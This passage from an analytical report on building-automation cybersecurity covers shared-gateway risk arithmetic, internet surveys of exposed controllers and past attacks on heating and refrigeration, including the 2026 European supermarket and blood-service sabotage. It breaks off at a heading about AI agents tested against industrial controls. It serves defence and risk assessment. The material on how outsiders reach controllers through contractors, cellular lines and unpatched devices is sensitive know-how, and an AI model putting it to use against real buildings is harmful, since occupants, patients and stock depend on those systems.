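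The flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 in the record. The score is high because an attacker would need no password and no action by an employee, and would gain full control, but the difficulty of the attack lowers it. In its February 20 assessment, CISA listed no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not reliably automate the attack. In April, the chance that someone would exploit the flaw within 30 days was about 0.4 percent, according to a statistical forecast in the same record.

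These ratings describe one flaw in the first months after its disclosure. They do not measure the risk to a building whose owner never installs the update, which is common in operational technology. Kovacs says the flaws also affect an older family of devices, but the GCVE record lists a fixed version only for the current SmartServer. Owners of the older devices may have to isolate or replace them.

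Even with the update installed, an intruder who logged in to the gateway with a stolen password could operate the pumps and fans connected to it.

### An illustrative risk calculation

A simple calculation shows how sharing a gateway changes the risk. The probabilities are invented and are not estimates for real buildings.

Suppose a building has four separate systems, for heating, ventilation, lighting and door access. Each has a 2 percent chance of compromise in a given year, and a compromise of one has no effect on the others. The chance that an attacker takes over at least one is

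1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or 7.8 percent.

The chance of losing all four systems in the same year is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. The expected number lost, averaged over many such buildings, is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08.

Now suppose the owner connects all four systems to one gateway that also has a 2 percent chance of compromise, and that anyone who controls the gateway controls everything behind it. The owner now has a 2 percent chance of losing all four systems and otherwise loses none. The expected number lost is still 4 × 0.02 = 0.08.

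The gateway may well be riskier than the systems it replaced, for instance because the maintenance contractor can log in to it remotely. If remote access raises its risk to 6 percent, the expected loss rises to 4 × 0.06 = 0.24.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance of losing at least one system | Chance of losing all four | Expected number lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate systems, 2% each | 7.8% | About 0.00002% | 0.08 |
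| One shared gateway, 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.08 |
| One shared gateway, 6% | 6% | 6% | 0.24 |
| One well-protected shared gateway, 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.04 |

In 100 such buildings with separate systems, attackers would take over about eight systems a year, nearly all in different buildings. If the buildings had shared gateways, each with a 2 percent chance of being taken over in a year, attackers would also take over about eight systems, but these would be all the systems in two buildings. At 6 percent, six buildings would lose all their systems. Fewer buildings would be affected than with separate systems, but attackers would take over three times as many systems in total.

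Losing four systems together may be more than four times as bad as losing one. Staff who can run the heating by hand for a day may be unable to run the heating, ventilation, lighting and doors by hand at the same time, and the owner may have to close the building. The expected number does not reflect this because each lost system adds the same amount to it, whether that system is lost alone or with others.

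The result also depends on three other assumptions, one of which is that the separate systems fail independently. Real systems often share something, such as a contractor who uses one password for all of them. If an intruder had a 1 percent chance of stealing that password, the chance of losing all four systems would be at least 1 percent even without a gateway. The calculation therefore exaggerates the safety of separate systems when they share people, passwords or suppliers.

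The estimate also assumes that the gateway gives an attacker full control of all four systems. If the gateway could command only the heating and ventilation, and could only read data from the other two, an attacker who compromised it would take control of two systems instead of four. At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss would be 0.04 systems, half the original figure. Limiting what a gateway can command reduces the damage even if the chance of a break-in stays the same.

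The last assumption, that the gateway is the only way in, can by contrast understate the expected loss, because an owner who installs a gateway may leave the old connections in place. If each system keeps its separate 2 percent risk and the gateway adds another 2 percent, each system's chance of compromise is 1 − 0.98², or nearly 4 percent. The expected loss is then about 0.16, twice what it was before the owner bought the gateway.

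### One place to protect

The same concentration can help the defender. In the example, a shared gateway does better than separate systems on average whenever its risk is below 2 percent. A risk that low may be achievable, because an owner can focus money and attention on one modern device instead of spreading them over four old ones. Unlike many pumps and thermostats, a gateway has enough computing power to require passwords, encrypt its connections and record who changed what.

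Manufacturers have begun to supply more of this protection as standard. At the 2026 conference, Tridium said its policy was to make the secure setting the easy one and often the only one. Recent versions of Niagara encrypt stored configuration files, and its dedicated controllers start only software that Tridium has signed. These are the company's own descriptions of its products, and owners of older versions do not benefit until they upgrade. Honeywell plans to introduce a new generation of Niagara during 2027, but many older installations will probably remain in use well after that because building equipment lasts so long.

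A central gateway can also make mistakes easier to find. Niagara's dashboard warns the operator when encryption is off, and the 13 flaws reported in 2025 depended on encryption being off. With four unconnected systems, someone would have to inspect each one. The warning helps only if the person who reads it has the authority to act.

The advantage disappears if there is a way around the gateway, such as a contractor's unrecorded cellular device. Securing the gateway is therefore not enough if the owner never looks for such devices. The later section on network separation and remote access covers how owners can close both routes.

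Updating a shared gateway takes planning because the operator may be unable to monitor any of the connected systems while it restarts. Heating and ventilation continue if their controllers can run without the gateway. Any schedules or links between devices that the gateway itself runs will stop, so the owner has to choose a time when the building can do without them.

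## How many building systems can be reached from outside

The third premise is that outsiders can reach many building systems, since a gateway that joins a building's systems is useful to them only if they can connect to it. Internet surveys have found tens of thousands of exposed building controllers and gateways, though these are probably a small share of all the systems in use. An unknown number of others can be reached through a contractor or an office network.

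### How surveys find control devices

Companies such as Censys and Shodan send short messages to addresses across the internet and store the replies in searchable databases. A reply may include the device's manufacturer, product name and software version. Some researchers search these databases, and others run their own scans.

The quickest test is whether an address accepts connections on the port, or numbered channel, that a protocol normally uses. But other software may use the same port. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) instead uses scans that start an exchange in the protocol itself and check the reply. In an earlier study it describes, Wu and colleagues found 270,283 addresses with open ports. Only 106,382 of these replied as a control system might, so counting open ports alone would have made the total about two and a half times as large.

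Even a reply in the right protocol can leave doubt about whether an address belongs to a real device. *Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices* (Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues, 2024) reports a two-week scan run from the Technical University of Denmark in December 2023. In that scan, 28,787 addresses responded to a Modbus request, but only 6,108 supplied the device information it asked for. The scan sent each address a single standard message to limit the load on the network, so some of the others may be real pumps or meters that do not support the request. The most generous count from this scan is therefore almost five times the strictest.

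### What distorts the counts

Security researchers run honeypots, which are decoys that imitate real devices to attract and study attackers. Mladenov and colleagues looked for decoys by checking for known honeypot software, the type of network hosting the address, and an unusually large number of open ports. They estimated that decoys made up about 15 percent of exposed control systems in April 2024 and 25 percent in January 2025. For some protocols the share was as high as 92 percent.

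These estimates could be too high or too low. Mladenov and colleagues had low confidence in about a third of the decoys they identified, so some of those may be real equipment. But *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) found that Shodan's decoy labels appear to depend on known signatures, which a new or realistic decoy would not match. In August 2026, Censys (2026) removed some hosts (devices or computers with an internet address) from its published counts after deciding they were probably not real control devices.

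Many control devices have internet addresses that change, so the same device can be counted more than once. A chiller controller on a mobile connection that gets a new address every month would appear 12 times in a yearly total. Umbelino (2026) therefore prefers monthly counts in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a report from the security company Bitsight. Monthly counts reduce the double counting but do not remove it, since an address can also change within a month.

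Surveys also miss real devices. Rodda and Mavroudis note that equipment that uses an unusual port or does not identify itself is hard to count. Austin, a researcher at Censys, warns that surveys of industrial protocols can overlook operators' control screens, which often use ordinary web or remote-desktop software. Some surveys cover only IPv4, the older internet address system, including Shadowserver's *Accessible ICS Report*, which notifies network owners of exposed control devices.

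### Current totals

Censys and Bitsight publish the newest worldwide totals, and neither company found rapid growth. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives about 134,000 exposed control-system hosts in early 2026, up 4 percent from about 129,000 in 2024. Bitsight's Umbelino found about 180,000 addresses a month during 2025, and Modbus and Niagara accounted for around half of them.

The gap between the two totals is not unusual. In late 2024, SecurityWeek reported that Censys had counted 145,000 exposed systems, while a Shodan search showed about 110,000. Censys's current figure for 2024 is lower than the one it published then, probably partly because of the hosts it has since removed.

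All these totals include factory, water and power equipment. Counts of building systems alone are older or narrower. Censys' *17K Building Control (BACnet) Servers Connected to the Internet* reported 16,899 exposed BACnet servers. The count is undated but probably from about 2018, because Censys described a flaw catalogued in 2017 as the most recent one in Niagara. Yaben and colleagues found 7,251 BACnet servers in December 2023. They used different methods, and their results overlapped little with those of Censys and Shodan, so the lower number does not show that exposure fell by more than half.

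Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) has more recent counts for Niagara, with 43,167 exposed systems in June 2025 and 40,200 in March 2026, a fall of about 7 percent. Between those dates the count rose above 62,000, and Censys could not explain why. A swing that large makes the 7 percent fall weak evidence that owners are improving their security.

| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Result |
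|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Undated, probably about 2018 | BACnet servers | 16,899 |
| Yaben and colleagues | December 2023 | BACnet servers | 7,251 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | 2024–25 | 17 control protocols | About 150,000, including decoys |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published August 2025 | 15 control protocols | 68,243 |
| Umbelino | 2025, monthly | 15 control protocols | About 180,000 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Control-system hosts | About 134,000 |
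| Censys | March 2026 | Niagara systems | 40,200 |

Censys found more than 40,000 exposed control devices in the United States in 2024, and more than half used building-control protocols, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report*.

Researchers rarely know how many building systems exist, so they usually can't calculate what share is exposed. A rough estimate is possible for Niagara because its maker, Tridium, reports more than one million instances of the software. If that figure is right, about 4 percent of Niagara instances are exposed. The share could be higher if many of the million have been retired, or lower if some of the exposed ones are decoys.

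### TrendAI's survey around data centres

In *An Invisible Attack Surface* (2026), the security company TrendAI studied exposure near American data centres, where a cooling failure can shut down servers within minutes. Its researchers took the coordinates of 1,063 data centres from a published list and searched Shodan's records for control devices within one kilometre of each. They did not contact any of the devices. The list over-represents large facilities that appear in public records.

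The search returned 73,847 raw records. Filtering and removing duplicates left 14,510 combinations of device and port. TrendAI then scored how likely each was to be real control equipment rather than a decoy, a misconfigured web server or another researcher's test system, and kept 6,300, or 8.5 percent of the original records. False matches were especially common for one protocol used by electricity and water companies, making up about 90 percent of its apparent matches, partly because ordinary encrypted servers use the same port. Only four devices using it passed the filter.

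TrendAI describes the 6,300 results as devices, but they came from only 3,991 internet addresses. Several devices may share an address, but some devices may also be counted more than once because they respond on several ports, so the number of separate devices could be well below 6,300.

BACnet accounted for 3,664 of the results and Niagara for 1,453, together 81 percent. Modbus accounted for only 159. Exposed building controls therefore far outnumber exposed factory or power-grid equipment near these data centres.

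TrendAI also found that 143 of the 3,991 addresses, or 3.6 percent, answered on more than one control protocol. Of these, 125 used both Niagara and BACnet. TrendAI interprets them as gateways, which could give an intruder access to several building systems at once. That interpretation is likely correct for the Niagara addresses, since Niagara is designed to connect systems, but two separate devices behind one router could produce the same result.

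### Whether newer data centres are more exposed

TrendAI claims that newer data centres are more exposed than older ones. It counted a data centre as exposed if its search found at least one control device nearby.

| First permit issued | Data centres | With a device nearby | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 266 | 13 | 4.9% |
| 2010–2015 | 203 | 17 | 8.4% |
| 2016–2020 | 267 | 27 | 10.1% |
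| 2021 or later | 327 | 43 | 13.1% |

TrendAI suggests that builders now work in a hurry, that newer equipment comes with remote access, and that modern cooling needs more automation. These explanations are plausible, but the location data are too coarse to show that the pattern they would explain exists.

Shodan estimates a device's location from the records of internet providers, which often register a large block of addresses to an office or a city centre. Every device that uses an address in the block then appears to be at that spot. TrendAI's 6,300 results fell on 82 points on the map. Fifteen of these points, all close to official city centres, held 92 percent of the results, and the largest held 925.

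The 13.1 percent is the share of newer data centres that stand near a place where a provider has registered its addresses, which may be far from the devices themselves. If a provider registered its addresses to a city hall and three new data centres opened within a kilometre of it, all three would count as exposed, even if every device were in a hotel or school across the city. A data centre 20 kilometres away could have an exposed chiller and still count as unexposed. The figure may therefore reflect where companies build data centres more than how they secure them.

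The evidence is also weaker than the number of data centres suggests, because data centres near the same point share the same result. If they were independent observations, a difference as large as 13 in 266 against 43 in 327 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But only 100 of the 1,063 had any device nearby, so a few clusters of new construction could produce much of the difference. Where TrendAI did find devices, it found more around the oldest data centres (an average of 85.7) than around the newest (49.1), which points the other way.

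TrendAI acknowledges that it cannot assign devices to particular buildings, but argues that this strengthens its main finding, because the devices are real and are in the same markets as the data centres. That argument reasonably supports the claim that many building systems in those cities are exposed, but it does not support the comparison by age. Sixteen devices from manufacturers that specialize in data-centre cooling and power provide better evidence about data centres themselves. Some probably serve data centres, though others may be in the server rooms of ordinary offices.

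### Claroty's survey of organizations

Claroty's *State of CPS Security 2025* (2025) avoids the location problem because it starts with known organizations. It covers more than 467,000 building management devices in 529 organizations, including property companies, retailers, hotels, data centres, hospitals and industrial firms.

Claroty found that 75 percent of the organizations had building devices with known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used somewhere. Sixty-nine percent had flaws linked to ransomware, software that criminals use to lock systems and demand payment. In 51 percent of the organizations, devices with such flaws were also insecurely connected to the internet.

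Claroty defines the 51 percent in two different ways. Its summary of the findings lists all three figures as shares of the organizations it studied, which would make the 51 percent about 270 of the 529 organizations. Its June 25 press release (Claroty, 2025) presents the 51 percent as a share of the organizations that have known exploited vulnerabilities. Those are 75 percent of the total, so the share of all organizations would be about 38 percent, or roughly 200. The first definition fits the way the three figures narrow step by step, but 38 percent is the safer minimum to quote.

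Both versions count organizations, not devices. *Three-quarters of building systems exposed to cyber risks* (Mitchell, 2025) reported the 75 percent as a share of building systems, which makes the problem sound much larger. Organizations in the survey had nearly 900 devices on average, and one affected device was enough for an organization to be counted. According to the press release, only 2 percent of devices in the worst-affected organizations combined all the risks. Even if those organizations owned all 467,000 devices in the survey, 2 percent would be about 9,300.

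The 529 organizations may also differ from building owners in general. Many smaller owners have no security staff and would be unlikely to appear in such a survey.

### Systems that are reachable but not exposed

Internet scans miss building systems that an intruder can reach only indirectly.

One way into a building system is through its contractors. TrendAI notes that equipment suppliers often require remote access for maintenance, and that the easiest arrangement puts the device directly on the internet, where a scan can find it. A virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that requires a login, is safer and hides the device from scans, but someone with the contractor's password could still reach it. The cellular gateways that Reeve and colleagues described raise a similar problem. A gateway that only sends data out to a contractor's online service doesn't have to accept unsolicited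 connections, but anyone who takes over the service may be able to send commands back through the gateway.

Published figures do not show how many buildings depend on remote access by outside contractors, but security companies describe it as common. Claroty lists unmanaged remote-access tools used by outside firms among the main risks to building systems. Nozomi Networks' *The Unseen Devices and Remote Access Contractors* describes financial institutions as relying on contractors whose remote access nobody monitors. Both companies sell products that would help with the problem.

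Attackers can also reach building systems through office networks. Rodda and Mavroudis consider an intruder who enters a company's office network and finds a computer that is also connected to the company's control equipment. They compare the usual defence to a walled garden, in which owners protect the boundary and leave the devices inside undefended. This is cheaper than replacing the equipment, but the whole defence fails once someone gets past the boundary.

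Facilities staff sometimes create a third route by ordering a separate internet line for the building controls without involving the IT department. TrendAI found that most of the devices in its study used business internet services instead of the networks of large data centres. It concluded that "the firewalls protecting the servers do not protect the chillers." In a rented building, the line may belong to the landlord, so a tenant with excellent security may have no say over the controls that cool its servers.

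A separate line can expose the building controls even if the office network is well protected. If the controls also connect to the office network, the line may let outsiders into that network too. The IT department may never discover the line, because it usually scans only the addresses it knows about. According to Censys, CISA warned in July 2026 that operators, suppliers and installers may have fitted cellular modems that are missing from records and routine scans.

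Such connections are also hard for outsiders to trace. About 70 percent of the exposed control-system hosts in the Censys survey were on consumer and mobile networks, where public records usually name the internet provider, not the equipment's owner. One American mobile network carried 10 percent of the worldwide total (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). When Yaben and colleagues contacted organizations in Denmark, several replied that they had not known their devices were exposed.

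Pogorelec also reports that more than 80 percent of exposed control-system hosts run an ordinary IT service, such as a web page or a remote login. An intruder might be able to use one of these without understanding BACnet or Modbus. Umbelino found that such services were slowly becoming more common on control devices as manufacturers added features. The number of ways to attack each device can therefore grow even if the count of exposed industrial protocols stays the same.

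### What surveys cannot show

Internet surveys cannot measure how many systems can be reached indirectly, because that depends on passwords, internal connections and firewall rules that an outside scan cannot examine. Claroty's approach can reveal more, but only for organizations that let someone inspect their networks. Once researchers have removed decoys and duplicates, the surveys can therefore establish a minimum number of systems that outsiders can reach, but not a maximum.

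Surveys do not establish how many exposed systems can be controlled from outside. Yaben and colleagues closed each connection once they had the identifying information and did not test what else the device would allow, a necessary limit because a test command could stop real equipment. The 7,251 BACnet servers they found could therefore include sensors that only report readings as well as controllers that would accept a new set point from anyone. The controllable share may be small, as it was for the water-facility screens that Censys studied (about one in ten).

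A count also gives every device equal weight, so the controller for a car park's lights counts as much as the gateway for a hospital's ventilation. TrendAI found that some devices expose the names of rooms and equipment, which can indicate what the devices are used for, but many reveal little more than a manufacturer and a version number.

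## What past attacks on buildings and similar controls have done

The fourth premise is that control over building systems can cause real harm. Attackers have cut off heating to homes in winter and spoiled food in hundreds of shops, so the premise holds for some equipment. But the record is short, and in some of its best-known cases nobody touched building controls at all. The table sorts seven cases by what the attackers affected. Availability here means the owner's ability to use the controls. (A later section covers campaigns in which attackers used AI.)

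| Case | What the attackers affected | Effect on buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | Office and payment computers | None reported |
| Johnson Controls, 2023 | A supplier's office computers | None reported |
| Intrusions in Asia, 2021 | Computers used to configure building controls | None reported |
| Lappeenranta, 2016 | Availability of controls | Heating and hot water stopped |
| German office building, 2021 | Availability of controls | Staff had to operate the building by hand |
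| Lviv, 2024 | Physical process | Apartment buildings lost heating |
| European refrigeration, 2026 | Physical process | Food spoiled, and some stores had fires |

### Target and Johnson Controls

In late 2013 criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. They entered Target's network with login details stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania firm that serviced refrigeration and air conditioning. They stole card numbers for almost three weeks, until Target removed the malicious software from its tills in mid-December.

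Fazio, the contractor whose login the attackers used to breach Target, said it used its connection only for billing, contracts and project management, and did not remotely monitor or control Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. Nobody reported any change to a store's equipment. People still describe the breach as an attack through the air conditioning, but the theft could have happened in the same way through any supplier with the same access.

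The Target case does not support the fourth premise, because the harm came from stolen data. It is relevant to the third premise, because it shows that an outsider can use a contractor's password to get into a large company's network.

Johnson Controls makes building automation systems, so an attack on its products could have affected many customers at once. In September 2023 it told investors that a cyberattack had disrupted part of its internal IT. Press reports attributed the attack to a ransomware group that demanded $51 million. The disruption lasted for weeks, and the company later reported about $27 million in response costs for the last quarter of 2023.

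Johnson Controls said it had seen no evidence of any effect on its digital products, including its Metasys building automation system. That is the company's own assessment, but no customer is known to have lost control of a building because of the attack. It is less clear what the thieves took. American officials reportedly looked into whether the stolen files included floor plans and security details of government buildings, which could help someone enter one of the buildings later.

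### Intruders on engineering computers

In June 2022, the security company Kaspersky reported that it had found intruders at a telecommunications company in Pakistan, on the engineering computers that technicians use to configure building controllers. It traced the activity back to March 2021 and found related victims in Afghanistan and Malaysia.

Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues date this intrusion to June 2022, the month Kaspersky published its findings. They say the engineering computers gave the intruders access to the main network. The building system may therefore have been useful mainly as a way into other systems. Kaspersky did not establish the intruders' final aim but thought they probably wanted data.

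Anyone who controlled an engineering computer could probably have changed how the building ran. Kaspersky reported no such change, so the case shows that capable attackers have gained this kind of access, but not that they used it to cause physical harm.

### Heating controls in Lappeenranta

In autumn 2016, a flood of internet traffic overwhelmed the heating controls of at least two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland. The controllers kept restarting, so the heating and hot water stopped working. Outdoor temperatures were already below freezing, according to Privacy International's *As Finland freezes DDoS attack paralyses heating systems*.

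Published accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. Simo Rounela, chief executive of Valtia, which managed both buildings, estimated that the attack ran from late October to 3 November, according to Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter*. Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) gives 3 to 4 November. It also first reports that the buildings lost power for several days, but then describes only a loss of heat and hot water. Rounela's longer estimate is more credible because he was closer to the events, although the heating may not have been off for the whole week of the attack.

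Valtia switched the heating to manual operation and then reconnected the controls behind a firewall. The attackers apparently changed no settings and damaged no equipment, which probably made recovery simpler.

Nobody has established who sent the traffic or why. A news report archived by BreachExchange, a security mailing list, attributed it to Mirai, a network of hijacked internet-connected devices that had caused large outages elsewhere two weeks earlier. If that is right, whoever directed the traffic may not have known it would hit a heating system. Fidelix, which made the equipment, confirmed similar attacks on other systems in Finland, according to Security Affairs' *What does a DDoS with everyday life?*, but few details of those attacks are public.

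### Locked devices in a German office building

In 2021 an attacker locked hundreds of building automation devices that a German engineering company looked after, and staff had to operate the system by hand. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues do not say how long this lasted or who was responsible. According to trade press accounts, the devices were in an office building that used KNX, and staff switched the lights on and off at the circuit breakers. Outside specialists eventually helped unlock the devices.

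Unlike the controllers in Lappeenranta, which could work again once the traffic stopped, the German devices stayed locked after the attacker had left. If nobody can recover access, an owner may have to replace every device. The reported harm was mostly cost and inconvenience, because people could still light and use the building. No ransom demand has been reported, and the attacker's purpose remains unknown.

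### District heating in Lviv

The January 2024 attack on Lviv, Ukraine, is the clearest case in which somebody used a legacy protocol to cause physical harm. The target was a municipal company that supplies heat to apartment buildings, not a building automation system. Its controllers used Modbus, the least protected of the four protocols compared earlier. Dragos, an industrial security company, found the malware three months later and named it FrostyGoop.

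SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City’s Residents Without Heating*, citing Dragos, reports that the company's heating plant served 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days. Ukraine's security service gave a milder account to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, saying that more than 600 households had temporarily lost heating and hot water and that the company quickly restored both.

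If an apartment building holds 60 households of 2.5 people each, Dragos's figure of 600 buildings would mean 90,000 people, while the security service's figure of 600 households would mean 1,500. Local media placed the disruption in Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people, so Dragos's figure would cover most of the district and the security service's between 1 and 2 percent of it. Part of the gap may come from confusion between the buildings that the plant served and those that lost heat, or from a loose translation of "buildings" as "households", but neither explanation settles the question.

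OSW, a Polish research institute, reports that a military strike on Kyiv on 9 January left 6,000 apartment blocks without heating. The strike hit power plants, substations and boiler rooms, killed four people and injured 26. The city had restored heating to 90 percent of buildings by the evening of 12 January. The cyberattack on Lviv affected a tenth as many buildings, even on Dragos's figure, and the heating company did not have to rebuild its plant. But a household that loses heating for two days in winter is affected in much the same way by either kind of attack.

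### Refrigeration in 2026

The largest recent attacks hit refrigeration, which many shops and hospitals control in much the same way as heating and ventilation. On the weekend of 11 October 2026, attackers remotely started the defrost function of refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites early reports of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. France's finance minister later put the total at about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026).

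CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* (2026) reports that stores had to throw away food and that the overheated equipment started fires. The fires matter more to the fourth premise than the spoiled food, because fire can injure people who had nothing to do with the equipment.

A second wave followed on the night of 1 to 2 November. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026) counted dozens of affected stores in at least seven European countries. *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026) listed 11 countries, including Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom. James also mentioned Italy and a butcher's shop in Athens, but neither Italy nor Greece is on Martin's list. If all these cases were part of the same wave, it reached 13 countries.

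The second wave also changed settings in cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service. One report gave the new set point as 110 °C, in units that normally run at about −30 °C. The setting was high enough to stop the cooling, though the rooms would not have reached 110 °C. The service's monitoring and alarm systems detected the change. Staff regained control of some units and moved the contents of others, and the service reported no harm to health and no loss of blood products. It said the attack came through an outside supplier of refrigeration equipment.

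On 5 November CISA, the FBI and three other American agencies warned owners of industrial refrigeration about malicious activity around the world. The agencies said attackers could force units to heat and defrost continuously and could stop operators from seeing current temperatures. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) lists the possible effects as fire, lost stock, shorter equipment life, and illness from badly stored food.

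The agencies named no manufacturer or attacker, and their warning is not evidence of a successful attack in the United States. In August, freezers at several American military shops had unexpectedly switched to heating or defrosting. Matishak (2026), in *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks*, reports that investigators had not established whether these faults were related to the European attacks.

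The French broadcaster BFMTV reported that the European attacks had targeted older software on controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, but Danfoss had not confirmed this when Martin wrote about the October attack. It is also unclear whether the same people carried out both waves. Nobody had claimed responsibility by early November.

These attacks strongly support the fourth premise and, because the attackers worked remotely, the third. They provide little evidence about the first, because the American agencies blamed unpatched or internet-accessible controllers, which can be insecure whatever protocol they use. An owner who replaced an old protocol but left such a controller on the internet could still lose the contents of the freezers.

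### What decides how much harm follows

The same loss of control can be trivial in one building and dangerous in another, partly because buildings differ in thermal margin, the time before a space becomes too hot or too cold for whatever is inside it. In its checklist for cold store operators, *Critical Questions and Considerations for Cold Chain Storage and Dry Ice Operations*, CISA asks how long the site can stay within its temperature range if an attacker restricts access to the controls.

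A simple formula gives a rough answer for a building that loses its heating:

t = τ ln[(T₀ − Tₒ) / (Tₘ − Tₒ)]

Here t is the time available, T₀ the starting indoor temperature, Tₒ the outdoor temperature and Tₘ the lowest acceptable indoor temperature. The time constant τ is larger for buildings that lose heat slowly. The formula leaves out heat from sunlight, people and appliances.

Suppose a building has a thermal time constant τ of 80 hours, a figure invented for illustration, and starts at 21 °C. It would cool to 16 °C in about 22 hours if the outdoor temperature were 0 °C, and in about 10 hours if it were −20 °C. After 48 hours at −5 °C outdoors, the indoor temperature would be about 9 °C. A two-hour outage would have little effect in this building, but one as long as the outage Dragos described in Lviv could endanger an elderly resident.

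A server room is different because the computers produce heat all the time. If they give off heat at a rate P and it takes an amount C to warm the room and its contents by one degree, the room warms by ΔT in a time

t = CΔT / P.

With an invented load of 500 kilowatts and a heat capacity C of 60 megajoules per degree, the room would warm by 10 °C in 20 minutes. That is far less time than in the apartment building, and the weather hardly affects it.

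Both calculations assume that the attacker only turns the equipment off. The refrigeration attacks were worse because they made cooling equipment produce heat. A quick response could still prevent losses. James reports that somebody set the Athens butcher's refrigeration unit to 150 °C, that a technician needed about two hours to regain control, and that the owner said the meat was unharmed. In France the attackers struck overnight, when fewer people would have been in the shops to notice.

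Local safety limits protect against some of the worst outcomes, but they usually protect the machine or the people near it, not the service it provides. A limit device that stops a heating system before it overheats leaves residents without heat, as do controls that shut down when something goes wrong. In the news report about Lappeenranta on BreachExchange, someone familiar with the systems said they are designed to shut down for safety. He added that they would send no alarm even if the heating went off, so staff had to watch them actively.

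The fires in French stores also suggest that limit devices were missing, failed or did not cover what the attackers did. No published investigation has established which. A limit that works independently of the controller is more reliable than one the controller's software enforces, because an attacker who changes the software can also change the limit.

Alarms also need to be independent of the refrigeration controller. According to Martin, Claroty's researchers showed that a compromised controller could turn off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would still show the true temperature. The blood service has not said whether its alarms were independent, but they worked well enough for staff to save its stock.

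Manual operation limits the harm if the building has working hand controls and enough staff who know how to use them. Both were available in Lappeenranta and, at least for the lights, in the German office building. Running hundreds of shops by hand on the same night is harder, particularly if they all rely on the same few refrigeration contractors.

### An office, a hospital and a data centre

If the heating fails in an ordinary office on a winter morning, the employer can send everyone home, and the main loss is a day of work. The building may take many hours to get too cold, and an empty office that cools to 12 °C usually suffers no damage, though a longer outage in severe cold could freeze the pipes. Failures of door access and fire alarms are more serious because they affect people's ability to get out, so an attack could do more harm in an office that connects these systems to the same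 gateway as its heating.

Many people in a hospital cannot leave, including patients who are too ill to move. Some rooms depend on controlled airflow as well as temperature. In an isolation room, for example, fans keep the air pressure lower than in the corridor so that infectious air does not flow out. If the fans stop, that protection can disappear long before the room becomes uncomfortable. The hospital may also store medicines, samples and blood that spoil at the wrong temperature. But it is likely to have engineers on site at night, which many offices do not.

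Staff at the blood service could move blood products to another cold room before they spoiled, which is reassuring about storage. The case is less reassuring about patients, because moving them from an intensive care ward takes longer and is itself a risk to them.

A data centre has few people in it, so the direct danger to life is low, but it has perhaps the smallest thermal margin of the three, and the financial loss could be high. Servers normally slow down or shut down before heat destroys them, so the most likely result is an interruption to the services they provide. The harm depends on who uses those services, and the users may include hospitals and emergency services in other cities.

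Dragos argued earlier that an attacker must sustain an attack on cooling, which gives staff time to notice. That argument is also weaker for a data centre. If a room overheats 20 minutes after losing cooling, staff have only that long to notice the fault, identify it and restore the cooling. Operators often install spare cooling units for this reason. A spare unit helps when one machine breaks, but may not help if the same controller commands both.

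The fourth premise is therefore strongest for buildings where there is little time to react, or where people or stock cannot easily be moved. For most offices, it holds only when an outage is prolonged or life-safety equipment is affected.

### Why the record is thin

A handful of cases over 13 years is little evidence about millions of buildings. Attacks may be rare, or owners may seldom report them, and the two explanations call for different responses.

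Reporting duties have been weak. Johnson Controls told its investors about its attack, but a private landlord whose heating fails may have nobody to notify except the tenants. The European Union has begun to strengthen these duties. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, as CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026) explains. The EU's NIS2 Directive also requires the organizations it covers to report significant incidents to national authorities. The manufacturers' duty took effect one month before the refrigeration attacks began, so it cannot explain why earlier years were quiet, but it may produce a fuller record in future.

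Owners also cannot report an attack that they mistake for a fault. A controller that does not check who sent a command may have no sender to record, and many older devices keep few records. A set point that an intruder changed can look like one that a technician entered wrongly. The doubt can last for months. Investigators were still working in November on the August faults at the American military shops. In Lviv, residents knew at once that the heating had failed, but Dragos found the software only in April.

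Journalists are more likely to report attacks that leave homes cold or spoil food than intrusions in which the attacker looks around and leaves. Published cases therefore probably understate how often attackers get into building systems and overstate how much harm a typical intrusion causes.

Harmful attacks may be rare mainly because attackers have little motive. Thieves can sell card numbers, and ransomware groups can demand money for a company's files, but changing an office's temperature earns nothing by itself. Criminals could demand a ransom to restore a building's controls, though locking the owner's office computers is a more familiar way to get paid. States and others with political aims are the most likely to want physical disruption, and the attack on Lviv took place during a war.

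The refrigeration attacks weaken this reassurance because they disrupted hundreds of shops without any known demand for money. Matishak reports that European officials were alert to possible Russian sabotage. Russia has repeatedly denied this, and by early November no authority had publicly blamed anyone for the attacks. A spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin's news service that "it may never be possible to identify" who was responsible.

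## What AI agents have done in tests against industrial controls

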